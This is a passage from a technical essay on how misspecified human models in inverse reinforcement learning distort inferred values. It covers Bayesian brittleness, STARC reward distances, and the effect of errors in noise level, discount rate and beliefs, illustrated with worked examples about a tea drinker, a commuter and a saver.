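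The weighted distance is the amount by which the model's average log-probability at the true *θ*\* falls short of a perfect predictor's. With plenty of data, the learner finds the *θ* that predicts best. No *θ* can do better than a perfect predictor, so the best *θ* can improve on the fit at *θ*\* by at most this shortfall. If the best *θ* is a distance *x* from *θ*\*, strong log-concavity implies that *θ*\* fits worse by at least ½*cx*². So ½*cx*² is at most the weighted distance, which is the theorem. This argument needs only the assumed model to be log-concave, which its designers can check, although Hong and colleagues also assume it of the person.

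In the tea drinker's model, *c* captures how strongly choices respond to wants, which determined whether the learner's error was a matter of cents or dollars. It is the smallest value of *β*² · *p*(1 − *p*) over the allowed range of the preference *d*, where *p* is the predicted chance of tea. If *β* = 0.01 and *d* lies between −$20 and $20, 2/*c* is about 81,000. An unnoticed habit of 0.1 then puts the model at a weighted distance of only 0.00125 from the person, but the bound still allows an error of about $10.05. The actual error was $10. If *β* = 1 and *d* lies between −$2 and $2, 2/*c* is about 19, and the same weighted distance allows an error of 15 cents. The actual error was 10 cents.

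If *d* had no limits, *c* would be zero and there would be no bound. For example, a person who drinks tea every morning clearly prefers it, but we can hardly tell from their choices whether they prefer it by a lot or by an enormous amount.

The condition is that, as the reward parameter rises, an action that has become less preferred cannot become more preferred again. In Hong and colleagues' example, if someone already prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding will never lead them to prefer vanilla. It seems that any sensible person would meet this condition.

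They also give a counterexample in which a sensible person does not. Someone stands in the middle of a three-by-three grid, and moving up is worth *θ* or 10 − *θ*, whichever is larger. Moving up is the best choice when *θ* is at most 4 or at least 6, but not in between. The same move serves a different purpose at each end of the range. A learner that sees the person move up can explain it with a low *θ* or a high one, and if the two fit about equally well, a slight change in the human model can move the estimate from one end to the other. The 99 boring days have the same structure, since enjoying the work and wanting the goal are separate explanations with nothing plausible between them.

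We need data to know how often real behaviour meets the condition. Hong and colleagues derive versions of the bound for short-sighted people and for people with false beliefs about how the world works. In their experiments, some with human players of a video game, errors shrank as the model improved.

Even where the condition holds, good predictions are not enough to apply the theorem. The weighted distance compares the person with the model at the true *θ*\*, but we observe how well the model predicts at the *θ* the learner has inferred. At the inferred *θ*, the model with *β* = −1 exactly fits the mornings of the person who drinks tea 73 percent of the time, but if that person prefers tea by 1, its divergence from them at their true preference is 0.46. Experimenters can measure the weighted distance when they already know what people want, for instance because they set the task themselves,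 but a value learner cannot because it does not have this knowledge.

### Brittle inference

The difficulty also arises in *Bayesian inference*, which starts from a prior (the credence given to each hypothesis before seeing the data) and uses the probability of the data under each hypothesis to calculate a posterior (the credence given to each afterwards). Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, ask what happens to the posterior when the model is slightly wrong.

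When there are finitely many possible outcomes, small errors in a model have little effect on its conclusions. In the paper's example, a bag holds 102 coins, one of which always lands heads while the rest are fair. Someone draws a coin, flips it ten times and gets ten heads. The probability that it is the trick coin is about 0.91. Now suppose the other coins actually land tails 51 percent of the time, but the person calculating the probability assumes they are fair and thinks the bag holds only 100 coins. They still get about 0.91, while the correct answer is about 0.93.

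When outcomes are continuous, however, two people with almost identical models can reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Owhadi and colleagues prove this for two measures of closeness between probability distributions. The *total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The *Prokhorov distance* is similar, but also treats a small shift in the outcomes themselves as a small difference. Under either measure, and under mild conditions, models as close as we like to the original can lead to any conclusion that the original prior allowed, provided that the measurements are precise enough. This holds for any data and any number of observations.

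In one of their examples, two models estimate the average of an unknown distribution between 0 and 1 after a single observation of 0.5. Model A contains a range of hypotheses, some of which put most of the probability near 0 and others near 1. Model B is the same except in a narrow notch around 0.5, where 99.9 percent of its hypotheses give outcomes a billionth of the probability they have in Model A. The remaining hypotheses, which have no notch, put nearly all the probability near 1. Before the observation, both models estimate the average at about 0.5. Afterwards Model A still does, but Model B's estimate is close to 1, because its other hypotheses make the observation almost impossible. The total variation distance between the models is proportional to the width of the notch, which can be as small as we like. Hong and colleagues' thermostat example is nearly the same, but it has a spike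 at the observed action where Model B has a notch.

Requiring models to agree on a long list of summary statistics doesn't help either. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2018), in *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World*, fix prior beliefs about the average of the outcome, the average of its square, and so on up to any finite power. With precise enough data, the estimate of the average can still be anywhere between 0 and 1.

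Owhadi and colleagues defend the use of models like Model B against the objection that nobody would build one without knowing the data in advance. They argue that any test of sensitivity looks for the worst case given the data, so this objection would rule out all such tests. They also deny that the bad models are isolated cases, and argue that the same feature of inference produces both learning and brittleness.

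Their argument uses a different quantity, the probability that an outcome exceeds 0.75, when all we know beforehand is that we expect the average outcome to be 0.375. Before any data, the highest estimate consistent with this is 0.5. If every hypothesis gives the observed data the same probability, the highest estimate stays at 0.5, but we learn nothing from the data. If hypotheses may give the data anything from half to double a reference probability, the highest estimate rises to 0.8 for very precise data. With a factor of ten, it rises to 0.99. If the limit applies to each observation separately, even a factor of 1.1 lets the highest estimate reach 0.87 after ten observations and 0.9999 after fifty.

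Coarser measurement offers some protection. If the thermostat recorded only which tenth of the dial a setting fell in, the spike at 0.99 would raise the probability of a setting in the top tenth from about 6.1 to 6.2 percent, and the learner's inference would hardly change. Owhadi and colleagues suggest that simple, coarse models may be safer than sophisticated ones for similar reasons. But a long record of coarse choices can be as risky as one fine measurement. Any particular sequence of forty yes-or-no choices has a probability of about one in a trillion if each answer is equally likely, so two models could assign very different probabilities to the sequence that occurred and still be extremely close in total variation.

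### Closeness at the data

Sprungk (2019), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, proves that Bayesian inference is stable, and explains why this does not contradict the brittleness theorems. For each hypothesis, Owhadi and colleagues compare two models over all the data that might have occurred. Sprungk keeps the data fixed at what did occur, compares the log-probabilities that the two models give it under each hypothesis, and averages the gap over the prior. In the simplest case,

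total variation between posteriors ≤ (1 / *Z*) · average gap

The number *Z*, called the evidence, measures how well the hypotheses explain the data on average, on a scale where the best hypothesis scores 1.

By this measure, Models A and B are far apart. At the observed value of 0.5, their log-probabilities differ by about 20.7 (the natural logarithm of a billion) under 99.9 percent of the hypotheses. The notch is enormous at the outcome that occurred, even though it is negligible when averaged over possible outcomes. Both sides' theorems are correct, but the two sides disagree about whether this model is "slightly wrong" because they average over different things.

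The spike in the thermostat example is a harder case for Sprungk's measure. It affects only people with *θ* below 0.001, so if all values of *θ* are equally likely beforehand, the average gap is 0.02. But those few hypotheses now fit the data so much better than the rest that *Z* is only about 0.001. The bound is then about 20, which is useless because total variation never exceeds 1. A small distance guarantees a stable conclusion only if the evidence, *Z*, is not too small.

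The type of distance matters less than what it compares. Owhadi and Scovel (2016), in *Qualitative Robustness in Bayesian Inference*, report that conclusions from a finite amount of data are robust to errors in the prior measured by KL divergence, but not to those measured by total variation or Prokhorov distance. Hong and colleagues also use KL divergence, yet their Theorem 2 is about instability. They use the divergence to compare predictions about the actions a person might take, and the spike adds almost nothing to it.

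Sprungk's measure is hard to apply to a value learner, whose hypotheses are reward functions. To calculate the gap, we would have to know how likely the person would have been to act as they did if they had wanted something else, which nobody can observe.

More data can widen the disagreement between two models. Sprungk's bound weakens as *Z* falls, and *Z* tends to fall as data accumulate, because fewer hypotheses remain plausible. In *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors*, Cvetković and Lie (2025) prove lower bounds showing that sensitivity to errors in the model generally rises as the posterior narrows.

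The tea drinker who chooses tea on 52 percent of mornings shows how this happens. With *β* = 1, a learner that ignores the habit of 0.1 and one that allows for it reach estimates ten cents apart. After 100 mornings, each estimate is uncertain by about 20 cents, and the total variation distance between the two posteriors is about 0.2. After 10,000 mornings, the uncertainty is down to 2 cents and the distance is 0.99. The first learner is now almost certain that the person prefers tea, although its estimate is off by only ten cents.

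## How should the error in the inferred values be measured?

An estimate that is off by only ten cents can make a learner serve the wrong drink, so any guarantee that a nearly right human model leads to nearly right values needs a distance between reward functions as well as one between models. Hong and colleagues measured the error as the squared distance between the inferred reward parameters and the true ones. Skalse and Abate object that this kind of distance can be large even when the learner has everything important right, and tiny when it has everything backwards.

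### Far apart but equivalent, close but opposite

Suppose someone can travel to work by bicycle, bus or car, and their reward function *R* gives 3 to cycling, 2 to the bus and 1 to driving. The ordinary (Euclidean) distance between two reward functions is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. By this measure, *R* is about 370 away from 100*R*, which gives 300, 200 and 100. Yet a learner that inferred 100*R* would make the same choices for this person as one that inferred *R*. The functions 0.001*R* and −0.001*R* are less than 0.01 apart, although the first ranks cycling highest and the second ranks driving highest.

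The same thing happens with every reward function that doesn't rank all policies equally. A value learner uses a reward function to choose between policies, so what matters is how the function ranks them. A policy's value is the total reward it collects on average, where a reward *t* steps from now is multiplied by *γ*ᵗ and the *discount factor* *γ* is a number below 1. Skalse and Abate look for a distance between reward functions that is small if and only if it would be safe to pursue the inferred function in place of the true one.

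### Changes that leave the ranking alone

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two reward functions rank all policies alike exactly when we can turn one into the other by combining these changes:

- *Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- *Redistribution* moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without altering the average. If the bus is late half the time, a reward of 2 for every trip is equivalent to 3 for a punctual trip and 1 for a late one.
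- *Potential shaping* assigns a number Φ(*s*), called a potential, to each situation *s*, and adds *γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′.

Potential shaping is the least obvious of these. Suppose *γ* is 0.9, and a railway station has a potential of 10 while everywhere else has a potential of 0. A traveller earns 9 extra points on reaching the station, loses 1 for each step they wait there, and loses 10 on leaving. If they leave at once, the loss of 10 comes a step later and counts for 9, which cancels the gain. If they wait for one step, they lose 0.9 for waiting and 8.1 for leaving, which also adds up to 9. The extra terms cancel like this along any path, leaving only the potential of the starting point, which no policy can affect.

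### A distance that ignores these changes

Skalse and Abate measure the error in a reward function with a *STARC distance*, short for Standardised Reward Comparison. The version they use most has three steps:

1. Among all the reward functions that differ from *R* only by potential shaping and redistribution, take the one with the smallest Euclidean length.
2. Divide it by its length, unless the length is zero.
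3. Do the same for the other reward function, and take half the Euclidean distance between the two results.

The commuter faces the same simple choice every day, so the smallest equivalent of *R* is what remains after subtracting the average. The rewards 3, 2 and 1 become 1, 0 and −1, and dividing by the length turns these into 0.71, 0 and −0.71. Starting from 100*R* leads to the same three numbers, so its distance from *R* is 0. Starting from −*R* leads to −0.71, 0 and 0.71, at a distance of 1, which is the maximum and always means that the two rankings are opposite. A reward function that is indifferent between all policies is 0.5 away from every one that is not. (Skalse and Abate also give 0.5 as the approximate distance between two reward functions at right angles to each other, but their formula gives 0.71.)

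An older distance, called EPIC, was still the most widely cited when Skalse and Abate wrote. They avoid it because it is sensitive to redistribution. Redistribution alone can turn any reward function into two others whose EPIC distance is as close to the maximum of 1 as we like. Almost every human model predicts the same behaviour for both, because redistribution doesn't change an action's average reward. A learner with a perfect human model could therefore have a large error under EPIC even though its choices would be perfectly good.

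The main argument for STARC concerns regret. Suppose *R*₁ is the true reward function and a learner has inferred *R*₂. The learner replaces a policy *π*₁ with another, *π*₂, that *R*₂ ranks at least as high. Writing *J*₁(*π*) for the value of a policy under *R*₁, the loss obeys

*J*₁(*π*₁) − *J*₁(*π*₂) ≤ *U* · (max *J*₁ − min *J*₁) · *d*(*R*₁, *R*₂)

where *U* is a constant for the environment and the bracket is the gap between the best and worst policies. A small distance therefore guarantees a small loss, relative to what is at stake. There is also a bound in the other direction, because for any two reward functions some replacement costs at least a fixed multiple of the distance. Skalse and Abate prove that any distance with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

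Nobody has found an argument this strong for a particular distance between planners. The argument for STARC distances does, however, depend on a demanding standard. Suppose a learner infers values of 3 for cycling, 1 for the bus and 2 for driving. It has ranked the best option first, and would do no harm if it only ever recommended cycling. The STARC distance between its values and the true ones is still 0.5, because if it had to choose between the bus and the car, it would choose the car and lose half the difference in value between the best and worst ways to travel. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their notion of regret is strong and that a weaker one might allow more permissive distances. The argument also leaves some freedom in choosing a distance, since two distances can agree up to constant factors and still disagree about which of two errors is larger.

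### Which wrong models can a learner tolerate?

With a distance between reward functions in hand, Skalse and Abate can state what it means for a human model to be good enough. The learner assumes a planner *f*, while the person acts through *g*. They call *f* *ε-robust* to misspecification with *g* if all of the following hold:

- Whenever *f*(*R*₁) = *g*(*R*₂), the distance between *R*₁ and *R*₂ is at most *ε*.
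- Whenever *f*(*R*₁) = *f*(*R*₂), the distance between *R*₁ and *R*₂ is at most *ε*.
- Every policy that *g* can produce, *f* can produce too.
- *f* and *g* are not the same model.

The first condition is the main one, and it requires the learner's estimate *R*ₕ to lie within *ε* of the true reward function *R*\*. The condition on *f* alone requires the model to work when it is correct. Without it, a model that assigns the same policy to two very different reward functions could pass if *g* never produced that policy. The requirement about which policies *f* can produce ensures that the learner never sees behaviour that is impossible under its model.

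Skalse and Abate's Theorem 1 covers any human model that gives two reward functions the same policy only if the distance between them is zero. Under the STARC distance, Boltzmann rationality meets this condition but perfect rationality does not, because a perfectly rational commuter cycles every day whether the rewards for the three options are 3, 2 and 1 or 3, 1 and 2. In all but the simplest environments, a learner that assumes perfect rationality cannot guarantee a small error even when that assumption is true, so it cannot guarantee one under any misspecification either.

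For models that do qualify, *f* is *ε*-robust to misspecification with *g* if and only if *g* differs from *f* and there is a rule *t* for altering reward functions such that, for every *R*,

*g*(*R*) = *f*(*t*(*R*)) and *d*(*R*, *t*(*R*)) ≤ *ε*

In other words, the person must act exactly as the model predicts for someone with slightly different wants.

The alteration has to be small relative to how strongly the person prefers some policies to others. Apart from changes that preserve the ranking of policies, *t* may move a reward function by at most about 2*ε* times the length found in step 1 of the STARC calculation. (The 2024 conference paper has *ε* instead of 2*ε*, which the longer version corrects.) For example, a commuter might be Boltzmann-rational except that they always act as if cycling were worth 0.1 less than it is. When the true rewards are 3, 2 and 1, this bias hardly matters.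 When they are 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, it moves cycling from first place to last. A fixed bias of this kind therefore fails the test, however small, but a bias that shrinks in proportion to the strength of the person's preferences can pass.

### Circular, or merely exact?

Half of the proof of Theorem 1 shows where the rule *t* comes from. Suppose *f* is robust to misspecification with *g*. For each *R*, let *t*(*R*) be the reward function the learner would infer from the behaviour of a person who wants *R*. Then *f*(*t*(*R*)) = *g*(*R*), because the inferred reward function fits that behaviour, and *t*(*R*) is within *ε* of *R*, because *f* is robust. So *t* describes the learner's mistake, and the theorem amounts to the statement that a model is close enough when relying on it leads to a small mistake.

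The distance between two models can be measured by the worst error in the inferred values that results from mistaking one for the other. This distance is a pseudometric among models that meet the theorem's condition and can all produce the same policies. Two Boltzmann models with different levels of noise are at distance zero, because changing *β* only rescales the inferred rewards.

Defining closeness by the values works when we compare two models that someone has written down, and Theorem 1 is then exact and useful. A researcher who suspects that people discount the future hyperbolically can write this down as *g*, calculate what a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality would infer for various wants, and see how far each answer is from the truth. The theorem rules out any model that cannot be rewritten as *f* with slightly altered rewards. But the test is circular when we ask whether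 a real person is close enough to *f*, because checking that *t* changes the person's reward function only slightly requires knowing what the person wants.

The 2023 paper by Skalse and Abate contains almost the same theorem without any distance. In that version, an inferred reward function is "close enough" if it belongs to the same class as the true one, such as the class of all reward functions with the same ranking. Replacing classes with a distance let them tell small errors from large ones but did not change the logic of the proof, in which a model's error is still measured by the error in the values it leads to.

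### Assuming that a nearby reward explains the behaviour

Some recent work assumes the condition in Theorem 1. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that chooses the conditions in which to watch an expert, as when a robotics lab varies the friction of the objects a person handles. Their main results require the expert to be noisily optimal with a known level of noise. They relax this by assuming that the expert acts as the model predicts for some nearby reward function, which must be the same in every environment. This covers a person who is slightly mistaken about the task or a little more random than the learner assumes.

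Under this assumption, a policy based on the learned reward function loses at most, up to constant factors, the usual estimation error plus the expert's shortfall, which is how much worse the expert does than the best policy under the true reward function. More demonstrations shrink the estimation error but not the shortfall. A robot that copies a skilled operator may only need to do about as well as the operator, but for a value learner this guarantee is modest. If Alice really wants to finish her paper early, her shortfall is everything she loses by procrastinating, and a machine that also put the paper off until the last day would satisfy the bound.

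The lemma also defines "nearby" very strictly, using ordinary distance. With the settings from Villin and colleagues' experiments, the vector of reward parameters can have a length of up to 1, but the reward function that explains the expert's behaviour must be within about 0.000005 of the true one. Larger differences may well be harmless, but the lemma does not cover them.

If the expert is more or less random than the learner assumes, the STARC distance between the inferred and true reward functions is zero, because both rank policies in the same order. Under Villin and colleagues' measure there is still a loss, because they include a bonus for randomness in the value of a policy. The expert trades this bonus off against reward, so a learner that gets the scale of the rewards wrong makes the wrong trade-off. This loss is small for small errors, since their bound on it grows with the square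 of the proportional error in the noise level.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) distinguishes the reward that a model implies from the reward the agent actually has. It does this for the maximum-entropy model, in which people earn a bonus for unpredictability as well as their ordinary reward. For the commuter's simple choice, this model gives the same probabilities as Boltzmann rationality. The paper proves that, as long as the person takes every action at least occasionally, the logarithm of each action's probability is a reward function that always fits. If a commuter cycles 67 percent of the time, takes the bus 24 percent and drives 9 percent, the logarithms are about −0.4, −1.4 and −2.4. Subtracting their average gives about 1, 0 and −1, which is the standardised form of *R* before rescaling.

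As long as the environment and discount factor stay fixed, these logarithms rank policies the same way as any other reward function the model could infer from the same behaviour. The learner's conclusions about what the person wants therefore only restate how often the person does things. If the person is not a maximum-entropy agent, this *model-implied reward* is still well defined, but it may differ from the *structural reward* that actually drives the person. The paper's error bounds limit how far an estimate can be from the model-implied reward, but not how far the model-implied reward can be from the structural one.

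The word "misspecified" has more than one meaning here. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a problem is misspecified only if no reward function in the learner's class reproduces the expert's behaviour. Skalse and Abate count a model as misspecified whenever it differs from the person's true planner, even if it fits the behaviour perfectly, and their definition of robustness requires a perfect fit. If someone's procrastination looks exactly like a love of leisure, a model that attributes it to a love of leisure is well specified under the first definition but misspecified under the second. Only Skalse and Abate's definition captures the error that matters to a value learner.

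### Small differences in behaviour

Nobody can check closeness in values directly, so it would help if closeness in behaviour guaranteed it. Skalse and Abate call *g* a *δ-perturbation* of *f* if the two models' policies are never more than *δ* apart for the same reward function. In other words, the largest-gap distance between the two planners is at most *δ*. They prove in Theorem 2 that *f* is *ε*-robust to all *δ*-perturbations whose policies *f* can produce if and only if reward functions more than *ε* apart always lead *f* to policies more than *δ* apart.

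To see why the condition is necessary, suppose *R*₁ and *R*₂ are far apart but *f* gives them almost the same policy. Now imagine people who match the model except that those who want *R*₁ act as it predicts for *R*₂, and vice versa. Their behaviour is always within *δ* of the model's predictions, but a learner watching someone who wants *R*₁ will see exactly what it expects from someone who wants *R*₂.

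Theorem 3 shows that no continuous human model meets this condition with STARC as the distance between rewards and something like Euclidean distance between policies. A model is continuous if small enough changes in the reward function always produce small changes in the policy, as in Boltzmann rationality. The result holds for every *ε* below 1 and every positive *δ*. So no matter how closely a continuous model matches people's behaviour, that alone does not rule out the learner inferring the exact opposite of what someone wants.

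The proof uses people who are almost indifferent. Suppose a person's rewards for cycling, taking the bus and driving are 0.01, 0 and −0.01. With *β* = 1, a Boltzmann-rational person chooses them 33.7, 33.3 and 33.0 percent of the time. Reversing the rewards reverses the percentages, so no option's share changes by more than 0.7 of a percentage point. But the two reward functions rank all policies in opposite orders, and their STARC distance is 1. Dividing the rewards by ten brings the two policies about ten times closer and leaves the STARC distance at 1. The same happens with any continuous model, because as the rewards shrink, both policies must approach the policy the model predicts for someone who is completely indifferent.

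Requiring reward functions to have some minimum length does not exclude these cases if we measure the length before standardising, because potential shaping can increase it. In the commuter's case, shaping can add 100 to every reward, giving 100.01, 100 and 99.99 for one person and 99.99, 100 and 100.01 for the other. Both reward functions are now long, but the two people's preferences are still opposite and as faint as before.

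Choosing a human model that responds only to the ranking of rewards, and ignores their size, doesn't solve the problem either. If a continuous model predicts the same behaviour for *R*, 0.1*R*, 0.01*R* and so on, by continuity it must also predict that behaviour for a reward of zero. This holds for every *R*, so the model predicts the same behaviour whatever people want. Perfect rationality ignores the size of rewards but avoids this problem because it is not continuous. However, it already failed for a different reason.

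### Does it matter if the person hardly cares?

A natural objection to Theorem 3 is that mistakes about people who are almost indifferent do almost no harm. If someone's rewards are 0.01, 0 and −0.01, a learner that gets them backwards sends the person by car, and the person loses 0.02 in reward per trip. This is a total failure under the STARC distance only because the loss is compared with the most that the person could have lost. Villin and colleagues leave out that comparison, so the loss stays small on their measure. Skalse and Abate concede that their proof shows a problem only for reward functions close to zero, and that such reward functions may seem unlikely. They also point out that a single bad pair of reward functions is enough to violate their definition of robustness, and that one could instead require a small error only on a set that very probably contains the true reward function.

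The objection is strong. The commuter cycles 67 percent of the time, takes the bus 24 percent and drives 9 percent. Suppose a Boltzmann model with *β* = 1, given the commuter's true wants, predicts each of these chances to within one percentage point. Then the learner must rank the three options correctly, and the STARC distance between the inferred and true rewards is at most about 0.03. A small error in the model leads to a small error in the inferred values for this person because their preferences are clear.

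Very strong preferences can also make different values hard to tell apart. With *β* = 1, a person whose rewards are 10, 0 and −10 cycles more than 99.99 percent of the time, and so does a person whose rewards are 10, −10 and 0. They disagree about whether the bus is better than the car, and their rewards are 0.5 apart in STARC distance, but they use both so rarely that a tiny error in the model could hide the difference. If we standardise away the padding and then put both a lower and an upper limit on the strength of preferences, Boltzmann rationality does satisfy the condition in Theorem 2. For every *ε* > 0 there is then a *δ* > 0 such that if the error in predicted behaviour is below *δ*, the error in the inferred values is below *ε*.

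But choices do not show how much a person cares. As *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* notes, behaviour reveals rewards only relative to the level of noise, so strong preferences with a low *β* can look the same as faint ones with a high *β*, as they did for the tea drinker. People choosing between pension funds they do not understand may choose almost at random, even though much of their retirement income depends on the choice. We can dismiss errors about near-random behaviour as unimportant only if we assume that people who care a lot choose consistently. That assumption is the kind of claim about human rationality that the learner's model might get wrong.

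## What happens when the discount rate or another parameter is slightly wrong?

"Slightly wrong" seems easiest to define for the discount rate *γ*, which shrinks a reward for each step of waiting. If a learner assumes 0.90 and the truth is 0.91, the model is off by 0.01, and we can call that error small without a theory of distance between planners. Errors of this size are also hard to avoid, because estimates of how steeply people discount cover a fairly large range, as Skalse and Abate note.

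### A saver and a trip to the bank

Suppose someone can deposit $900 today and collect $1,000 in a year. They mildly dislike going to the bank, and would pay $1 to avoid the trip. They discount at 0.91 a year, so depositing is worth

−1 − 900 + 0.91 × 1,000 = 9

dollars more to them than keeping the money. If they are Boltzmann-rational with *β* = 0.1, they deposit 71 percent of the time.

A learner is given *β* and the sums of money, and has to infer how this person feels about the trip. It assumes a discount rate of 0.90, at which the deposit breaks even. From the 71 percent, it correctly infers that depositing is worth $9 to the person. Because the assumed rate leaves no gain from the money, it attributes the whole $9 to enjoyment of the trip. A machine that relied on this conclusion would send the person to the bank even when they had nothing to deposit.

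The learner's error is $10, the gap of 0.01 multiplied by $1,000. If the true rate were 0.9001, the error would be ten cents, and the learner would correctly infer that the person dislikes the trip. A small enough gap does no harm when the sum of money is fixed, but for any given gap, the error grows without limit as the sum increases.

### Why no gap is small enough

The deposit works like potential shaping, which adds *γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for each step and changes no decision at the rate *γ*. Give having money in the bank a potential of −1,000 and everything else a potential of 0. Shaping at 0.90 then takes away 900 when the person deposits and adds 1,000 when they collect, and at 0.90 these cancel. To see what such terms do at 0.91, we can split them up:

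0.90Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) = [0.91Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)] − 0.01Φ(*s*′)

The part in brackets is potential shaping for a discount rate of 0.91, so it doesn't change any decision at that rate. The remaining term adds a reward of −0.01Φ(*s*′) for each arrival at *s*′. If the potential there is 1,000, the added reward is −10, which far outweighs any preference of size 1.

In Skalse and Abate's example, an agent can go straight to its destination or stop somewhere on the way. Adding 0.90*x* to the reward for reaching the stop and subtracting *x* from the reward for leaving it doesn't change the value of the route with the stop if the discount rate is 0.90. If the rate is 0.91, the route's value changes by (0.90 − 0.91)*x*, which is −10 when *x* is 1,000. Since *x* can be any positive or negative number, some choice of *x* will reverse the agent's preference between the routes, however close the two rates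 are.

Their Theorem 4 generalises this to every human model whose predictions stay the same under potential shaping at the discount rate it assumes, including perfect rationality and Boltzmann rationality. If the person's rate differs at all from the assumed rate, no such model can guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true reward functions in any environment where actions affect what happens next. A guarantee of 0.5 is very poor, because a learner that ignored the person and concluded that they were indifferent between all policies would never be more than 0.5 away from the truth.

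The actual error can be larger than 0.5. At a discount rate of 0.90, depositing is worse than not depositing by 1 under the saver's true rewards, but better by 9 under the inferred rewards. The two rankings are opposite, so the distance is 1.

In 2023, Skalse and Abate proved that a learner with the wrong discount rate is not guaranteed to meet even a less demanding standard, which is that the reward function it infers has the right best policies. They presumed then that two nearly equal rates would at least lead to similar rankings, but Theorem 4, published a year later, shows that this is not guaranteed either.

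### At which rate should we compare the rewards?

A reward function ranks policies differently depending on how much later rewards count, so the STARC distance needs its own discount rate. Theorem 4 holds whichever rate we choose, but the reason it holds depends on the choice.

A bank enthusiast who cares nothing for the money but values the trip at $9 would deposit 71 percent of the time, just as the saver does, so the learner has to infer the same reward function for both. If we compare reward functions at 0.90, the discount rate the learner assumes, the saver's rewards favour not depositing and the enthusiast's favour depositing, so the distance between them is 1. By the triangle inequality, the inferred reward function must be at least 0.5 away from one of them.

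Comparing at 0.91, the person's own rate, is a problem because several reward functions fit the behaviour at the assumed rate of 0.90. One gives 9 for the trip and nothing for the money. Another gives 909 for handing the money over and −1,000 for getting it back, which also comes to 9 at 0.90, since 909 − 900 = 9. At 0.91 the second comes to −1, so a learner that inferred it would have the person's preference backwards. This can happen even when the human model is exactly right. Skalse and Abate prove in their longer paper that two reward functions can produce the same behaviour at one discount rate and still be at the maximum distance of 1 when used at another.

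A learner could avoid such strange answers by choosing a reward function that fits at every discount rate, and one exists for any Boltzmann-rational person. It penalizes each action by how much worse the person considers it than the best one available. For the saver, this means 0 for depositing and −9 for keeping the money. None of these rewards is delayed, so the assumed rate makes no difference, and at 0.91 this reward function ranks policies exactly as the person does. But it describes their choices only under the present terms. If the bank cut the repayment to $950, depositing would leave the person $36.50 worse off, yet it would still score higher under this reward function. Hong and colleagues point out that the reason to infer a reward function, instead of copying the person's policy, is to use it in environments the learner has not seen.

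### A slightly wrong account of the world

Theorem 5 gives the same result for the assumed chance that each action leads to each outcome. People act on what they believe about these chances, so a learner can misread someone whose beliefs are slightly off. The theorem covers any human model whose predictions stay the same under redistribution of reward between an action's outcomes, which is almost every sensible model. The result holds even if the chances differ for only one action in one situation.

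If a commuter believes that her bus is late half the time and punctual otherwise, a reward of 1,002 for a punctual trip and −998 for a late one averages 2 per trip. The reverse, −998 for a punctual trip and 1,002 for a late one, also averages 2. A learner that assumes this belief cannot tell these reward functions from each other or from a constant reward of 2. But if the commuter believes that the bus is late 49 percent of the time, the first reward function averages 22 and the second averages −18. If cycling is worth 3, the bus is then much better than cycling under the first and much worse under the second.

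The rewards must be this large only because the two beliefs are so close. Skalse and Abate also describe an agent on a grid, where the learner is wrong about whether the floor is slippery. With an error that big, two reward functions made of small numbers can match perfectly on the slippery floor and be exact opposites on the firm one.

### Why a wrong noise level does less harm

A wrong noise level *β* only rescales the inferred rewards, so they still rank all policies correctly. A wrong discount rate does more harm because it changes what a later reward is worth relative to an earlier one.

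The person's *β* may depend on what they want, so the learner can be wrong by a different factor for each person. But each person's *β* must be the same in every situation. Suppose someone is twice as consistent at work as at home, and a mistake lowers their reward by 2 at work and 3 at home. A learner that assumes *β* = 1 everywhere, which is correct only at home, infers losses of 4 and 3. It still identifies the best action in each place, but it wrongly ranks the mistake at work as worse. Skalse and Abate prove that an error in a single overall *β* is the only kind guaranteed to preserve the Boltzmann model's ranking.

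### Bounds on the same errors

Hong and colleagues study the same two errors and reach a more hopeful conclusion. They model people as noisily rational but with a wrong discount rate or false beliefs about the world. For the discount rate, their Corollary 5 limits the weighted distance (the average KL divergence between person and model):

weighted distance ≤ 2*A* · *R*ₘₐₓ · |*γ*₁ − *γ*₂| / ((1 − *γ*₁)(1 − *γ*₂))

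where *A* is the number of actions, *R*ₘₐₓ is the size of the largest possible reward, *γ*₁ is the assumed rate and *γ*₂ is the person's.

Corollary 4 does the same for beliefs:

weighted distance ≤ 2*A* · *R*ₘₐₓ · Δ / (1 − *γ*)²

Here Δ measures the error in the assumed beliefs. For each action in each situation, the differences between the probabilities the person believes and those the learner assumes are added up, and Δ is the largest total. This covers biases such as the illusion of control, in which people overestimate their control over chance events. Hong and colleagues model it by raising each probability to a power and rescaling. With a power of 2, someone facing a 70 percent chance of success acts as if it were about 84 percent.

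In both formulas, the bound shrinks to zero as the error in the parameter does, but the constants are large. With rates of 0.90 and 0.91, two actions and rewards no larger than 1, the first bound is about 4.4. That is 40 times the divergence between someone who drinks tea on 73 percent of mornings and a model that predicts 50 percent. The bound falls to 0.04 only if the true rate is about 0.9001. The problem is worse for more patient people, because errors about the future add up over more steps. Dividing by the denominator multiplies the gap between the rates by about 111 at 0.90 and 0.91, and by about 11,000 at 0.99 and 0.991.

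Both corollaries limit only the error in predicted behaviour. Hong and colleagues' Theorem 3 limits the error in the inferred rewards, but it requires strong log-concavity and a single best-fitting reward function. The learner in the bank example meets these conditions if it considers only values between −$20 and $20 for the trip. Given the person's true feelings about the trip, its model predicts that they will deposit 47.5 percent of the time, but they actually deposit 71 percent of the time. The divergence for this choice is 0.11, which gives a maximum error of about $14.75 under Theorem 3. The actual error was $10. If the true rate were 0.901, the limit would be $1.54 and the actual error $1.

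### How both results can hold

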